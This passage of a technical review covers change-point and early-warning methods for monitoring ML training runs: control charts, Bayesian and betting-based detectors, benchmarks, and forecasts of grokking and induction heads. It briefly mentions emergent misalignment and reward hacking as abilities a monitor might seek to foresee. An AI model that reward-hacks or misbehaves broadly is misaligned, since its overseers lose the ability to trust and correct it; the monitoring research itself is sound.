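If the team fits the response to the live run, a fault that begins at the same step as a planned change becomes part of the estimated effect, and the detector treats it as normal. Teams often change several things when they restart a job, so new faults are likely then, as the bug in the 1.8-billion-parameter run illustrates. It is safer to estimate the response from a small run beforehand and raise an alarm if the large run departs from it. If that isn't possible, the team can suspend the loss alarm for a fixed period, such as the 1,000-step warmup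 in the K2 run, and rely on held-out tests during that period.

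## Which methods degrade gracefully when several assumptions fail together?

A real loss curve has a downward trend, correlated noise and spikes at the same time, so correcting for only one of these does not make it fit the classical assumptions. The practical questions are how much worse each method gets when its assumptions are only partly true, and whether anyone would notice the decline.

### Measuring the damage

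A method degrades gracefully if its errors grow slowly as an assumption fails more badly, and if its output shows that they are growing. The errors to track are the false-alarm rate, the detection delay and the error in the estimated change point. An engineer can measure all three by adding a shift at a known step to a healthy log, then adding increasing amounts of drift or correlation.

The table gives the approximate average run length of a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5, set for an average of one million, when the baseline is too low, when neighbouring readings have correlation φ, and when both are true. The values come from Siegmund's approximation, with the noise variance multiplied by (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

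| Correlation φ | Correct baseline | 0.1σ too low | 0.2σ too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 113,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 110,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.3 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 700 |

A correlation of 0.1 raises the false alarm rate about as much as a baseline error of 0.1σ, and neither would be visible in a plot. Together they make false alarms about 50 times as frequent, which is less than the 80 times we would get by multiplying their separate effects. An engineer who expected one alarm in a million steps would get about 50, so the failure would at least be noticeable.

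An error in the other direction can go unnoticed, because a falling loss leaves an old baseline too high. In the artificial record with no change point, the CUSUM detects a one-sigma rise in about 24 readings if the baseline is fresh, but takes at least 170 if the rise begins 300 readings later. If the rise begins after 600 readings, it only brings the loss back up to the baseline, so it looks normal on the chart. A second CUSUM for falls would raise an alarm after roughly 400 readings and show that the baseline was out of date, so it is worth running even if only rises matter.

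Penalised break-dating fails sooner, but its failure is easier to spot. With 10,000 readings and the Bayesian penalty, a total decline of 0.17σ is enough for a false break to improve the penalised fit. The number of false breaks then grows more slowly than the decline. The artificial record falls about 100 times as far and produces about 28 of them. These are all downward steps of similar size, which should make anyone suspicious.

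### What the benchmarks found

Calculations like these cover only the violations someone thought to include. *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (van den Burg and Williams, 2020) tested 13 methods on 37 real series, including oil prices, air passengers and the flow of the Nile. Five people marked the abrupt changes in each series, without seeing its name, dates or values. They generally agreed, but some found it hard to decide what to mark when a change was spread over several readings.

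The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of reported changes that match a marked one) with recall (the share of marked changes that a method finds). A reported change matches if it is within five readings of a marked one. Van den Burg and Williams also scored a baseline that always reports no change, and no method did significantly better than it at default settings.

The scoring rule helps the baseline by counting the first reading of every series as a change that all annotators marked and all methods found. If all five annotators also mark one real change, the baseline finds one of the two changes with perfect precision, for an F1 of 0.67. If two of the five mark nothing, its F1 rises to 0.82. Its strong result therefore partly reflects how few changes the series contain.

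A later benchmark uses series that have more changes and are closer to machine timings. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) uses 174 records of software speed, with about six changes marked in each by Mozilla's engineers. The table gives F1 scores from both benchmarks. The 2020 figures are for series with a single variable. "Best" is the score with the best settings for each series, chosen using the marked changes, so it is an upper limit that nobody could count on reaching.

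| Method | 2020, default | 2020, best | Mozilla, default | Mozilla, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report no change | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Binary segmentation | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| PELT | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Bayesian online | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Robust Bayesian online | 0.40 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Capped-loss segmentation | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| CUSUM | – | – | 0.22 | 0.52 |
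| EWMA | – | – | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Shewhart | – | – | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The control charts did badly in the Mozilla benchmark. Besbes and colleagues blame their sensitivity to settings, but the scoring rule probably contributed. A CUSUM with common settings takes about ten readings to detect a one-sigma shift. If the benchmark used the alarm time as the date of the change, a correct alarm could fall outside the five-reading margin and count as both a false alarm and a miss. The Bayesian detector could avoid this because it can date a change earlier than the reading at which it detects it. The scores are therefore weak evidence against using control charts as alarms, though they show that default settings are unsafe.

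Mozilla's existing method compares the 12 to 24 readings before a candidate date with the 12 after it. Its F1 score was 0.71, with 99% precision but 58% recall. Requiring at least three of four offline methods to agree on a change worked better, with an F1 score of 0.78, 86% precision and 75% recall. Online methods benefited little from voting, and their best combined F1 score was 0.49.

Other recent benchmarks also find that settings matter a lot. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods on 1,500 series from three large software systems, marked by 14 experts. Accuracy varied considerably between systems, and optimal tuning raised F1 by 28% on average. *TSB-SEG* (Chavelli, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 methods on 592 series of up to 56,251 readings. PELT, binary segmentation and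 a method that repeatedly merges similar neighbouring segments tied for the best average rank at detecting changes, but no method was best on every dataset. Methods that also identify recurring states, including a relative of the sticky hidden Markov model, were among the weakest at finding changes.

None of these benchmarks contains a loss curve. Chavelli and colleagues define a state as having a stationary, distinguishable signature and exclude states that drift, but drift is the main difficulty with a falling loss. The longest series in the 2020 benchmark has 991 readings. Its closest match to a loss curve may be the US population series, which grows smoothly and in which people marked an average of 0.4 changes. A second score measures how well the reported segments overlap the marked ones. On the population series, reporting no change scored 0.80, PELT 0.51 and the Bayesian detector 0.22.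 On the Nile series, which has one clear drop, PELT and the Bayesian detector both scored about 0.88, and reporting no change scored 0.76.

### What one outlier does to a Bayesian detector

In the earlier example of the Bayesian online detector, nine readings averaged 0, the hazard was 0.01, and the next reading was 3. Consider the same example with a next reading of 10.

That reading has a density of about 10⁻²⁰ under the old segment and about 0.0008 under a new one. The odds of a new segment were only 1 to 99 before the reading, but afterwards they are about 10¹⁵ to 1 in favour. If the following reading is 0, the detector starts another new segment instead of returning to the old one. One bad reading has then produced two false change points and erased all the detector's information about the baseline.

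Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, limit this effect by replacing each density *f*(*y*) with

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{f(y)^{\beta}}{\beta}-c\right),\qquad c=\frac{1}{1+\beta}\int f(z)^{1+\beta}\,dz .$$

As the density approaches zero, this quantity approaches e^(−*c*), which is well above zero. This limits how much a very unlikely reading can count as evidence against the old segment. With β = 0.15, a reading of 10 in the example raises the probability of a change to only about 10%. If the next reading is 0, the probability drops below 1%, and if it is 10 again, the probability rises to about 95%, provided the estimates of each segment's mean are made robust in the same way. Detecting a real change therefore takes one more reading.

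Knoblauch and colleagues prove that, in a linear regression model with Gaussian noise, their robust detector can be set so that no single outlier makes a change more likely than not. They also show that assuming heavy-tailed noise helps little, because it makes an extreme reading more likely under both the old segment and a new one. Researchers usually remove the outliers from the borehole record before analyzing it. With them left in, the robust detector mistook none for changes, while the standard detector mistook eight, and over 40% of the changes it reported were false.

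That version is slow because it needs approximations at each step. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) presents a different robust formula with exact updates that runs about ten times as fast. In ten simulated records with 2% outliers, 91% of the new detector's detections were correct, compared with 60% for the standard detector, and it found slightly more of the true changes. Its average delay was 1.6 readings instead of 1.1, although ten records are too few to establish a difference. On data from the brief stock-market crash of April 2013, caused by a false report of explosions at the White House, it detected no changes, while the standard detector detected three.

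Their experiments took one setting from the complete record, so they were not quite online. A live monitor would have to take that setting from an earlier run.

Robustness to outliers doesn't help with a trend. In the 2020 benchmark, the robust Bayesian detector, at its default settings, scored well below a method that always reports no change. *Bagel* (2026) extends the Bayesian detector to linear models, which can include a trend or a daily cycle. In a Saturday-to-Thursday stretch of requests to language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, it placed breaks on Saturday, Sunday and Monday mornings. There were no labels to check these against. The breaks may well reflect the ordinary difference between weekends and weekdays, which would mean the model described normal behaviour wrongly.

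### Betting that something has changed

An e-detector can limit false alarms without a model of the noise. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) builds it from bets that don't make money on average unless something has changed.

Suppose a reference curve runs through the middle of the healthy losses, so that each new loss has at most a 50% chance of being above it, whatever came before. At each step, a bettor adds one unit to a pot and stakes half the pot on the next loss being above the curve. The pot then becomes

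$$M_n=L_n\,(M_{n-1}+1),\qquad M_0=0,$$

where *L* is 1.5 if the bettor is right and 0.5 if not. Losses that fall above, above, below and above the curve give pots of 1.5, 3.75, 2.4 and 5.1.

If nothing has changed, the bets gain nothing on average, so the expected size of the pot is at most the expected number of units added. The bettor adds one unit per step. If the alarm sounds when the pot reaches one million, the bettor must have added at least a million units by then, on average, so the average run length is at least a million steps.

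This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the noise, and the noise level can change at every step. A spike of any height multiplies the pot by only 1.5. The form of the change affects the delay but not the limit on false alarms. After a 1σ Gaussian shift, 84% of losses are above the curve and the alarm takes roughly 50 steps, about twice as long as a CUSUM that knows the distribution. After a 0.1σ shift, only 54% are above the curve, and a bettor who stakes half the pot usually loses money. Shin and colleagues show that the average of several pots with different stakes has the same guarantee, so one detector can detect both large and small shifts.

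They demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, whose winning and losing margins vary in both average and spread from season to season. They defined "no change" as an average margin of −1 point or worse and assumed only that no margin exceeds 80 points. Their detector found an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

If all the units ever added sum to at most one, the detector limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, much more slowly than with the rising boundary described earlier, whose delay grew to thousands of steps in the worked example.

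The guarantee holds only if the description of "no change" is correct. If the reference curve is too low by 0.1σ, 54% of healthy losses are above it, and the average run length drops from at least a million steps to roughly 20,000. With the same error, the CUSUM's average run length fell only to 113,000, so avoiding assumptions about the noise does not protect against a wrong curve. Correlation also breaks the guarantee. With φ = 0.5, a healthy Gaussian loss above the curve has a two-in-three chance of being followed by another, so the bets are no longer fair.

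A conformal martingale uses ranks instead of a reference curve. It defines "no change" as the readings being exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. The next reading is then equally likely to take any rank among the readings so far, and the bettor can stake half the pot on either the upper or the lower half of the ranks.

A falling loss is not exchangeable, because later readings tend to be lower. On the artificial record, a bettor who backs the lower half would raise a false alarm within about 700 readings, at a setting meant to allow at most one per million. A bettor who backs the upper half would rarely raise a false alarm but would miss real rises, because a raised loss can still be lower than most earlier readings. Subtracting the expected curve removes the trend, but any remaining correlation still needs modelling. Xie notes that successive interactions with deployed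 language models are also rarely exchangeable, and recommends conformal methods designed for dependent data.

When the pre-change distribution is unknown, healthy data can stand in for it. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, compare each new reading with a calibration set of independent readings taken before any change. They prove that the false-alarm guarantee holds as the calibration set grows, and in their tests 30 readings are enough. Thirty is unlikely to be enough for a run length of a million steps, because the mean of 30 readings is typically off by 0.18σ.

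### The methods compared

The table lists what happens to each method when one of the three assumptions fails. "Theorem" means someone has proved the statement, "Data" means it comes from simulations or real records, and "Inference" means it comes from calculations or reasoning based on how the method works.

| Method | Number of regimes unknown | Transitions gradual or overlapping | Regimes not stationary |
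|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Inference: no count needed, but needs a new baseline after each lasting change | Inference: a slow rise goes undetected until it exceeds *k* | Inference: false alarms multiply, or an old baseline hides real rises |
| Bai-Perron, PELT | Theorem: penalised fits can locate well-separated jumps without a count | Inference: one slow rise becomes several steps | Data: PELT did worse than reporting no change on smooth population growth |
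| Markov switching | Data: BIC added false states in simulations | Inference: one slow rise becomes a chain of states | Data: the model divided smooth image-classifier training into five states |
| Bayesian online | Inference: needs a hazard instead of a count | Data: several detections around one task switch | Data: outliers and smooth growth caused false changes; robust versions fix the outliers |
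| ETAS | Inference: no count needed | Inference: allows overlapping bursts, but can mistake lasting fragility for triggering | Data: can fit a changing background rate, but missed events can imitate a change |
| Reference trajectory | Inference: no count needed | Data: dated one slow fault to 60% of the run, when the raw loss showed it at 90% | Data: removes the trend if the runs have matching settings |
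| E-detector | Theorem: limits false alarms without a count | Theorem: the limit still holds. Inference: small changes can be missed | Theorem: allows any drift that fits the description. Inference: a wrong reference breaks the limit |

The evidence is weakest for ETAS, because its empirical results all concern earthquakes. The reference trajectory's estimate of when a slow fault began comes from a single training run.

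The methods differ most in the last column. Only the reference trajectory removes a trend, but it doesn't set an alarm threshold. CUSUM and the e-detector set thresholds but need a description of normal behaviour, so either can monitor the difference between a run and its reference. CUSUM is faster when the noise is close to Gaussian, and the e-detector is safer when the noise distribution is unknown. Neither is reliable with a poor reference, so the engineer should replay healthy runs through the complete monitor and count the alarms.

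### Which method suits which signal?

Machine timing comes closest to meeting the assumptions, so its alarms deserve the most trust, but it may not be stationary. *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (2025) reports that in 47% of the jobs studied, at least one worker lagged in more than half of the steps. It also reports that communication usually took up most of each step, and that step times both rose and fell. The best signal is therefore the difference between one machine's time and the median for machines doing the same work, measured before the machines wait for each other. A CUSUM with capped readings suits this signal, and offline voting methods can later estimate when the change happened.

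A timing alarm can have causes other than a faulty machine. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a study in which slow workers affected 42.5% of jobs, mostly because work was divided unevenly. The monitor described in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) found faulty machines in three cases during its first month. It also traced one slowdown to texts of varying length and another to a poor division of the model between machines.

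Removing slow machines also makes later changes easier to see. *Guard* (2026) reports that combining live monitoring with separate machine tests reduced the variation in speed between runs from 20% to 1%. If those figures are standard deviations, a 5% slowdown would have been 0.25 standard deviations before and 5 after.

The residual loss, the loss minus a reference curve, comes second. It is available at every step, and subtracting the reference removes the known trend, so a CUSUM or an e-detector can detect small shifts in it. Its weakness is that it depends on the reference, which may come from a smaller model or a formula.

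Checkpoint scores come third. They are the most direct evidence of what a network can do, but they are few and are supposed to improve. A Shewhart limit on the difference from a reference run can catch a large drop at the next test. A fitted S-curve or connected straight lines make more sense for dating the growth of a skill than a method that assumes flat segments. A few dozen checkpoints rarely provide enough data to justify a model with several hidden states.

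The raw loss is the worst signal for detecting a lasting change because it violates the stationarity assumption even in a healthy run, so the alarm has no fixed baseline. It is still useful for detecting spikes, because a score based on a trailing median can detect them without a reference curve.

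## Can a monitor warn before a transition happens?

The alarms described so far go off after something has changed. Real runs have given little advance warning. The gradient norm rose only in the last ten steps before a loss spike, and monitors of failing runs were not much better than guessing. An earlier warning is possible only if something measurable changes before the transition.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

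To anticipate a transition, climate scientists and ecologists look for a change in how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances. *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* (Lenton, Livina and colleagues, 2012) describes critical slowing down, in which a system responds more and more sluggishly as it nears a threshold where its state becomes unstable.

A one-variable linear model gives the statistical signs of it. Let *x* be the system's deviation from equilibrium. At each step, a fraction *k* of the deviation disappears and fresh noise with standard deviation *s* comes in:

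$$x_{t+1}=(1-k)\,x_t+\varepsilon_t .$$

Neighbouring deviations then have correlation 1 − *k*. Once recovery and noise balance, the variance *V* is the same at every step, so *V* = (1 − *k*)²*V* + *s*², which gives

$$V=\frac{s^2}{k(2-k)}\approx\frac{s^2}{2k}\quad\text{for small }k .$$

As *k* approaches zero, the autocorrelation approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit.

| Share recovered per step (*k*) | Steps to recover halfway | Autocorrelation | Variance (in units of *s*²) |
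|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.99 | 50 |

Warning signs such as rising variance appear late. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, use a model in which a stable and an unstable state merge and vanish at the tipping point. The recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to that point, so the variance has only doubled by the time the system has covered three-quarters of the distance. By their formula, detecting a doubled variance at the 95% level requires a window of about 110 times the original recovery time, 1/*k*. With *k* = 0.01 per step, the system would have to stay nearly unchanged for about 11,000 steps.

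Waiting longer is also risky, because noise can tip a weakened system before it reaches the tipping point. In their climate example, a 50-year window gives a usable warning only between a little over half and about 85% of the way to that point.

Slow recovery is harder to interpret in a training run than in a climate record, because a planned cut in the learning rate can cause it as well as a flattening minimum. Near a minimum with curvature *h*, an optimizer with learning rate η removes a fraction *k* = η*h* of any deviation at each step, so a drop in either η or *h* slows recovery and raises the autocorrelation. The variance can separate the two causes. It is roughly proportional to η/*h*, because the learning rate also scales the noise in each step, so a cut in η lowers the variance while a flattening minimum raises it.

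The falling loss would also need detrending first, and the way this is done can change the result. Lenton and colleagues found that the autocorrelation in one Greenland ice-core record rose or fell before an abrupt warming depending on the window length and the amount of smoothing.

### Jumps that give no sign

Now suppose there are two stable states, like two valleys with a ridge between them, and noise occasionally pushes the system over the ridge. If the first valley keeps its shape, *k* stays the same right up to the jump, and so do the variance and autocorrelation. The average wait is roughly

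$$\tau\approx\tau_0\,e^{\Delta E/T},$$

where Δ*E* is the height of the ridge and *T* is the strength of the noise. The chance of a jump in the next step doesn't depend on how long the system has already waited.

A valley can even steepen before a jump. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes systems in which this lowers variance and autocorrelation, which usually rise before a transition. *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) points out that many real tipping events resemble first-order transitions, which are jumps between separate states, while slowing down is a feature of second-order transitions, in which the existing state itself becomes unstable.

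Studying only records that contain a jump can produce a false warning signal. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, simulated 20,000 records from each of two models and kept the few hundred from each in which noise alone had caused a large excursion. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before these excursions, even in a model with only one stable state, where no transition can occur. Large excursions are rare but fast, so once one begins, successive readings move in the same direction. A researcher who studies only training runs that had a transition will find the same pattern, so any test of a warning also needs runs without a transition.

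### Losses that start to move together

In 2026, Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer published a method that instead checks whether the losses on different examples begin to fluctuate together. They reason that a new ability affects many examples at once, so it should cause these shared fluctuations before it works well enough to lower the losses.

The method first fixes a set of examples, called the probe set. At regular intervals, the training program computes the loss on each one and keeps the results from a sliding window of steps. It then calculates the covariance between every pair of examples over that window. They call this table of covariances the 2-datapoint reduced density matrix, by analogy with an object in quantum physics. (A second version replaces the window with small random changes to the weights, for use in the first few steps of training.)

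The warning signal is the variance of the matrix's eigenvalues, called the spectral heat capacity. Each eigenvalue measures how much the losses fluctuate along one shared pattern. Take four examples whose losses each have variance 1. If they fluctuate independently, all four eigenvalues are 1 and their variance is 0. If every pair has correlation 0.8, the eigenvalues are 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and their variance is 1.92. A second measure, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of patterns involved. It is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares, and it falls from 4 in the independent case to 1.4 in the correlated one.

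Hennick and Corlouer tested the method on deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful material makes a model misbehave more widely. They report that the signal rose before the known transition in essentially all these settings without tuning. But Howe (2026) points out in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that Hennick and Corlouer give no lead times or false-alarm rates.

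False alarms seem likely without careful calibration. A steady decline in loss shared by all the examples also produces one dominant eigenvalue, and so would a skill that the network learns gradually. Short windows also spread the eigenvalues by chance. For example, 100 independent losses measured 50 times give an eigenvalue variance of about 2, which is higher than in the strongly correlated example above.

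The choice of probe set matters even more, because the method can't detect an ability that none of the examples use. A small random sample covers most of what a network learns from a toy task. But if only 1% of the data depends on an ability, a random set of 100 examples has a 37% chance of including none that use it, and only a 26% chance of including the at least two needed for a shared fluctuation. An engineer who picks the examples by hand has to know in advance which ability to look for.

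### Does grokking announce itself?

Grokking is the usual test case because the training loss gives no hint of it. Several researchers report that other measurements do.

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) compares the distance between classes in the network's second-to-last layer with the scatter inside each class, and raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) looks for a fall in how evenly activity in the same layer spreads over different directions. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) updates the weights on one batch and then another, repeats the updates in the opposite order, and measures the distance between the resulting weights. A larger distance means a more sharply curved loss. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics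 for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) fits a linear model to short stretches of the network's log probabilities and raises an alarm when the fit becomes poor.

| Study | Task | Grokking runs with an early alarm | Lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golwala | Multiplication modulo 97 | 8 of 8 | 950 on average |
| Truong and colleagues | Addition modulo 97 | 10 of 10 | 1,020 on average |
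| Xu | Turning commands into action sequences | 11 of 12 | 800 to 112,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | Modular addition | 4 of 5 | 1,068 (median) |

These lead times end at the step where test accuracy reaches 95% to 99%, so they include the climb to that level. An alarm that went off when test accuracy first rose above its floor would therefore also have had some lead time.

The longest lead times are little help in predicting when grokking will happen. In the command task, Xu's alarm came between steps 700 and 3,000, whether grokking followed at step 1,700 or step 115,000. Xu finds that lead time grows slightly more than proportionally with the grokking step, but this follows from subtracting a small, fairly stable alarm step from a widely varying grokking step. In a second task, predicting how deeply brackets are nested, alarms at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500 preceded grokking at steps 44,000,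 32,000 and 29,000, so the run with the earliest alarm was the slowest to grok. An alarm that covers 97% of a run would barely beat random alarms on a Molchan diagram.

Truong and colleagues try to forecast when a run will grok, but their 95% interval is about 6,000 steps either way, for runs that grokked at step 14,360 on average. The entropy threshold they highlight, 0.609, is the average value at grokking. Individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some must have grokked before crossing the threshold. The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a separate rule, which is triggered by a fall of more than 0.05 within a short window.

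Runs that never grok are the harder test. Truong and colleagues also trained a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok, enough to easily meet the first condition of Xu's alarm, a tenfold rise. All eight of Golwala's runs in the table grokked, so we can't tell from them how often that alarm would be false.

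Wang and colleagues do report false alarms. Their rule caught 4 of the 5 grokking runs but also raised an alarm in 6 of the 12 runs that did not grok, so only 40% of its alarms were correct. With the same settings on another group of seeds, it caught none of the grokking runs and raised no false alarms.

### Grokking as an escape

If grokking is a jump over a barrier, these difficulties are to be expected. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) argue that it is in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, using a 170-parameter linear network with two features to learn. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, creates a stable state in which the network has learned only one feature. The network learned both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the data) from a random start, but when it started in the one-feature state, it stayed there for about 5,500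 epochs before abruptly escaping.

They then varied the learning rate η. If the noise comes from random batches, its strength *T* should be proportional to η/*B*, where *B* is the batch size, and the logarithm of the escape time should rise linearly with *B*/η. The relationship was almost exactly linear across five learning rates, with 50 seeds each.

A monitor could estimate the rate of such an escape but not predict its timing. If the chance of escape is constant and the average wait is 5,500 epochs, a tenth of runs would escape within about 580 epochs and another tenth would still be trapped after 12,700. A team could estimate the average wait from the learning rate and batch size, and use it to decide how often to test. Measuring the trapped network would not help predict the timing more precisely until the escape began.

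Ordinary grokking may not work this way. Ersoy and Wiesner had to place their network in the trap, and because it was linear, it could not memorise its data as grokking networks do. The timing of other runs also counts against a single escape. The waits for such an escape would have a standard deviation as large as their average, but Golwala's eight runs grokked at step 5,100 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 500. Crossing several similar barriers in turn would narrow the spread, but narrowing it that much would take about 100 barriers, and crossing that many is hard to distinguish from steady progress. Five of the runs by Truong and colleagues varied far more, from step 9,200 to step 26,500, so chance may matter more in their setup. In Golwala's task, steady hidden progress looks like the better explanation, and it can give a monitor something to measure.

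### A forecast with a score

Howe's study is the most careful test of advance warning so far. It concerns induction heads, which build on simpler previous-token heads that attend to the token just before the current one. Howe raised an alarm when the strongest previous-token head in a network's first layer reached a score of 0.10. The alarm was meant to forecast when the network could copy repeated text, defined as a gain of at least 2 nats at two consecutive checks.

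Thirty two-layer transformers, identical except for their seeds, were trained on an artificial language containing repeated passages. Models that formed previous-token heads earlier also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The heads formed a median of 975 steps before the models learned to copy, a lead of about 15% of the time copying took to appear. Aoyama and colleagues' formula uses only the training settings, so it would have predicted the same time for all thirty runs.

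A threshold on the training loss, chosen in hindsight to perform as well as possible, reached the same correlation of 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps because it detected the change as it happened. Judging whether a monitor gives early warning therefore requires its lead as well as its correlation.

Howe used 15 of the runs to set the width of the forecast interval, and all of the other 15 learned to copy within the resulting 300-step interval. The monitor is a moderate improvement on having none, because all thirty events fell between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and a fixed forecast of that range would have covered every run.

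The study also includes runs designed so that the ability could not form, which the grokking studies mostly lack. Ten networks were trained on the same language without repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head. None of them triggered the alarm.

Howe then fixed the rule, that the event would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and published it before training new networks:

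| Blind test | Events inside the interval | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

### Where the forecasts failed

The rule then failed when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, either of which made the gap between alarm and event about 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event, averaging 84%. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a proportional one, predicting the event at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. The new rule passed a third blind test, at a new learning rate, in all five runs.

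But the forecast becomes much less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 now gives an interval of almost 1,400 steps instead of 300, which is not much narrower than the natural range of the original thirty runs.

The alarm did worse on a "trap" language, which Howe designed so that the previous token helps to predict the next one. This makes previous-token heads useful even to a network that can never learn to copy, and the alarm sounded in all ten blocked runs. A combined rule, which also required an early sign of copying at the same check, raised no false alarms in those runs. In ten runs that did learn to copy, the combined rule correctly predicted the order in which they did so, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The sign of copying was also unreliable by itself, giving brief false alarms in two of those ten runs.

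Howe had earlier tried to forecast grokking, using 466 runs on arithmetic and handwritten digits, but most of those attempts failed under stricter testing. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median of 10,400 steps' notice on new seeds while keeping false alarms to 5% or less. It failed when Howe changed training to hold the size of the weights fixed, because the measurements that suppressed its false alarms no longer meant the same thing. Thresholds fitted on one task did not work on the other.

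In the arithmetic runs, no forecaster stayed within the 5% limit. Networks that had learned some structure but could never generalise showed more apparent progress than networks that were about to succeed.

A spectral probe that needed no labels looked the most promising of the methods that failed. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning in the first validation, but it raised false alarms on new blocked runs in the confirmation test. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to training rather than the approach of generalisation. Hennick and Corlouer's method is different but also spectral, and it has not faced a comparable test.

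### What a warning would need on a large run

Howe's forecast worked because earlier research had identified the components of an induction head. For most abilities that worry safety researchers, such as reward hacking, nobody knows of a comparable precursor. The trap language shows that even a known precursor has to be necessary for the ability and useless or nearly useless for anything else, unless a second signal supports it.

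A laboratory could make blocked runs now by training smaller models without the data an ability depends on, but it would need many of them. Howe calls the false-alarm rate certified because the properly combined rule raised no alarms in 33 blocked runs, but 33 clean runs only rule out a rate above about 9%, with 95% confidence. If an ability appears in one run out of 20 and the alarm never misses it, nearly two out of three alarms would still be false at a false-alarm rate of 9%. The false-alarm rate also has to be reported with the alarm, because an engineer needs it to decide whether to pause an expensive run.

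The networks trained in these studies are tiny. Xu's largest has about 1.5 million parameters, roughly 250,000 times fewer than the K2 Team's flagship, and Howe trained every network on a single consumer graphics card. Howe also checked public checkpoints from three larger model families, with up to about a billion parameters, and found that previous-token heads formed before copying in all of them. But the checkpoints are too far apart to show how much earlier the heads formed. One OLMo-2 model had the heads but could not copy at 1 billion tokens, and had both the heads and the ability to copy at the next checkpoint, at 21 billion.

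Howe says that public models offer only one run per configuration. The PolyPythias collection has ten runs at each size, but its checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart around the time induction heads form, so they could miss a lead of 16%, which would be only 200 to 400 steps.

The lead time could be even shorter on a large run. If induction heads formed in the flagship at about step 100, as Aoyama and colleagues' formula suggests, the alarm would come only 16 steps earlier, using Howe's proportion. Even if they formed at step 1,000, the lead would be only 160 steps. With checkpoints every 250 steps, the alarm and the transition could easily both fall between two consecutive checkpoints.
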